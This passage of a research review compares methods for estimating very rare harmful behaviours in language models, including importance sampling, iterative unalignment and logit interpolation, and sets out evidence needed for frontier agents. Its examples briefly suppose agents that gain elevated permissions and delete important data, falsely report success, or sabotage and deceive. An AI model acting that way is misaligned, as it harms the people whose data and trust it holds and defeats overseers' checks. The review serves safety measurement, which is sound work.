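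The direct results are a weak check at the lowest rates. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful response in the direct samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 10 percent chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. It enters the comparison only if it does, and its measured rate is then at least ten times too high. The evidence is therefore good for rates of 1 in 1,000, weaker at 1 in 10,000 and absent for the much lower estimates that the method also produces.

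Importance sampling can also supply the per-prompt rates that extreme-value forecasts need. Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences because sampling took too much computation, a problem Angell and colleagues propose their method to address. A combined forecast would inherit the errors of both methods. If the altered model doesn't fail in one of the ways the original does, the estimated rates on the worst prompts may be too low, and extending the fitted line would carry that error into forecasts for larger deployments.

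### Iterative unalignment

Angell's method needs some examples of the behavior to build and adjust the altered model, and these are hard to find if the behavior occurs once in 100 million samples. Yang and colleagues instead use iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model toward the behavior with a penalty for departing from the original. The training signal has to move the model toward the behavior, but it doesn't have to capture the full definition. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be whether it tries to delete the data, while the final estimate would count only runs in which both happened.

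The researchers tested the method on events whose true rates they could calculate, mainly whether a given word appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each position before the word appears, the model assigns a probability to the word coming next. Adding these probabilities up over each text and averaging the totals over many texts gives the exact chance that the word appears. If a word has a probability of 1 in 50 billion at each of 50 positions, a single text is enough to show a rate of about one in a billion, even though the word never appears in it.

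This gave reliable reference rates down to one in a billion for GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For ten words with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Even when training the copy was counted, the reduction was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy tested.

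The method saved less computation on more complicated events. The largest saving was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. At rates of about 1 in 10,000, training made the method use more computation than direct sampling. The larger model, Gemma-2, also needed more samples than GPT-2 for similarly rare words in 10-token texts, about 1,400 compared with about 350. The single-word tests had an almost ideal training signal, the probability of the word itself. Signals for sabotage or deception will be less direct, and the shortcut that provided the exact answers does not exist for those behaviors.

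The scoring rule can change which of these methods looks best. Under squared relative error, an estimate of zero has a penalty of 1 and an estimate 100 times the true rate has a penalty of 9,801, which favors methods that miss the event. Yang and colleagues instead measure error in factors of ten, so an estimate of zero has infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On small models, the paper's method often did best when both errors counted equally, while methods that tend to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more.

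### Logit interpolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate low rates without importance weights. They blend two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. A setting α controls the mixture, from 0 for a less safe version of Qwen 3 4B to 1 for the original. At intermediate settings, harmful responses are common enough to count. They found that once the harmful-response rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

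For example, if the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.5 and 1 percent at α = 0.6, the line reaches one in a million at α = 1. But getting two hits in 100 samples at α = 0.6, instead of the expected one, would raise the forecast to about 1 in 31,000. The actual procedure uses more points, which reduces this sensitivity. It also stops at the first setting with no hits, so the last points included tend to have more hits than expected, which may push the forecast upward.

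Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that produced no harmful response in 100 samples and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a request that did produce one above a request that didn't. Interpolation matched the ranking accuracy of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. This is useful for deciding which prompts to investigate, but it doesn't show that interpolation estimates the rates accurately, because a method can rank requests well even if every rate it estimates is wrong by a factor of ten.

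It also outperformed importance sampling in this test. However, Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the less safe model without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable.

### Access, evidence and assumptions

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rates checked | Models | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Token probabilities or many samples per prompt | Worst of up to 90,000 prompts | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | The trend among the worst test prompts continues |
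| Black-box tail estimation | Prompts and responses | Four direct comparisons; lowest estimate 1 in 4,300 | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Responses can be ranked by how close they came to the event |
| Importance sampling with steered models | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 14 billion parameters | The altered model covers every important way of failing |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and a training signal | 1 in a billion, for simple word events | 0.12 and 2.6 billion parameters | The same, and the signal leads to all of them |
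| Logit interpolation | Logits of two related models | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking requests | 4 billion parameters | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line |

These studies estimated the lowest rates for the simplest events in the smallest models. The only method tested on current frontier models needs the least access to the model, but it measured wasteful output on artificial prompts. None of the studies estimated the rate of a harmful action by an agent using tools over many steps.

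### Evidence needed for frontier agents

Developers could first test an estimation method on behaviors common enough to count. If an agent falsely reports success in 1 of 1,000 runs, one team can measure that rate directly with 100,000 runs while another estimates it from a few hundred, without seeing the first team's result. Repeating this for dozens of behaviors would show how often the method is off by more than a factor of ten on that model, with runs of realistic length. Good results at 1 in 1,000 would give some support to estimates of 1 in 10,000, but little to estimates of 1 in a billion.

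To check the coverage of importance sampling directly, a developer can take real failures from deployment logs or red-teaming and calculate their weights under the altered model. A good altered model makes each of them much more likely, so the weights should be far below 1. A weight of 1,000 would mean that the altered model produces that failure a thousand times less often than the original, and the estimate almost certainly leaves out others like it. Comparing estimates from several altered models, built in different ways, would also help, because disagreement between them can reveal gaps.

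The grader's false positive rate has to be low compared with the rate being estimated. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's responses, so false positives count toward the estimate. People can review the flagged samples with the largest weights, since these contribute most to the total.

The method is also harder to apply to agents, because an agent's run includes replies from tools, websites and other people. The probabilities of these replies cancel out of the weights if the same action would get the same response whichever model took it, but the test environment must still simulate the replies realistically. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with a simulated user but have not tested the extension. The developer would also have to run a deliberately less safe version of a frontier agent thousands of times,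 which is dangerous unless the environment is securely isolated.

The strongest evidence would come from forecasts that developers record before release and compare with real use, as OpenAI did with its replay method. At a forecast rate of one in a million, a billion responses should contain about 1,000 cases. A search that catches only a fifth of them would still find about 200, enough to tell whether the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the developer knows roughly what share the search catches.
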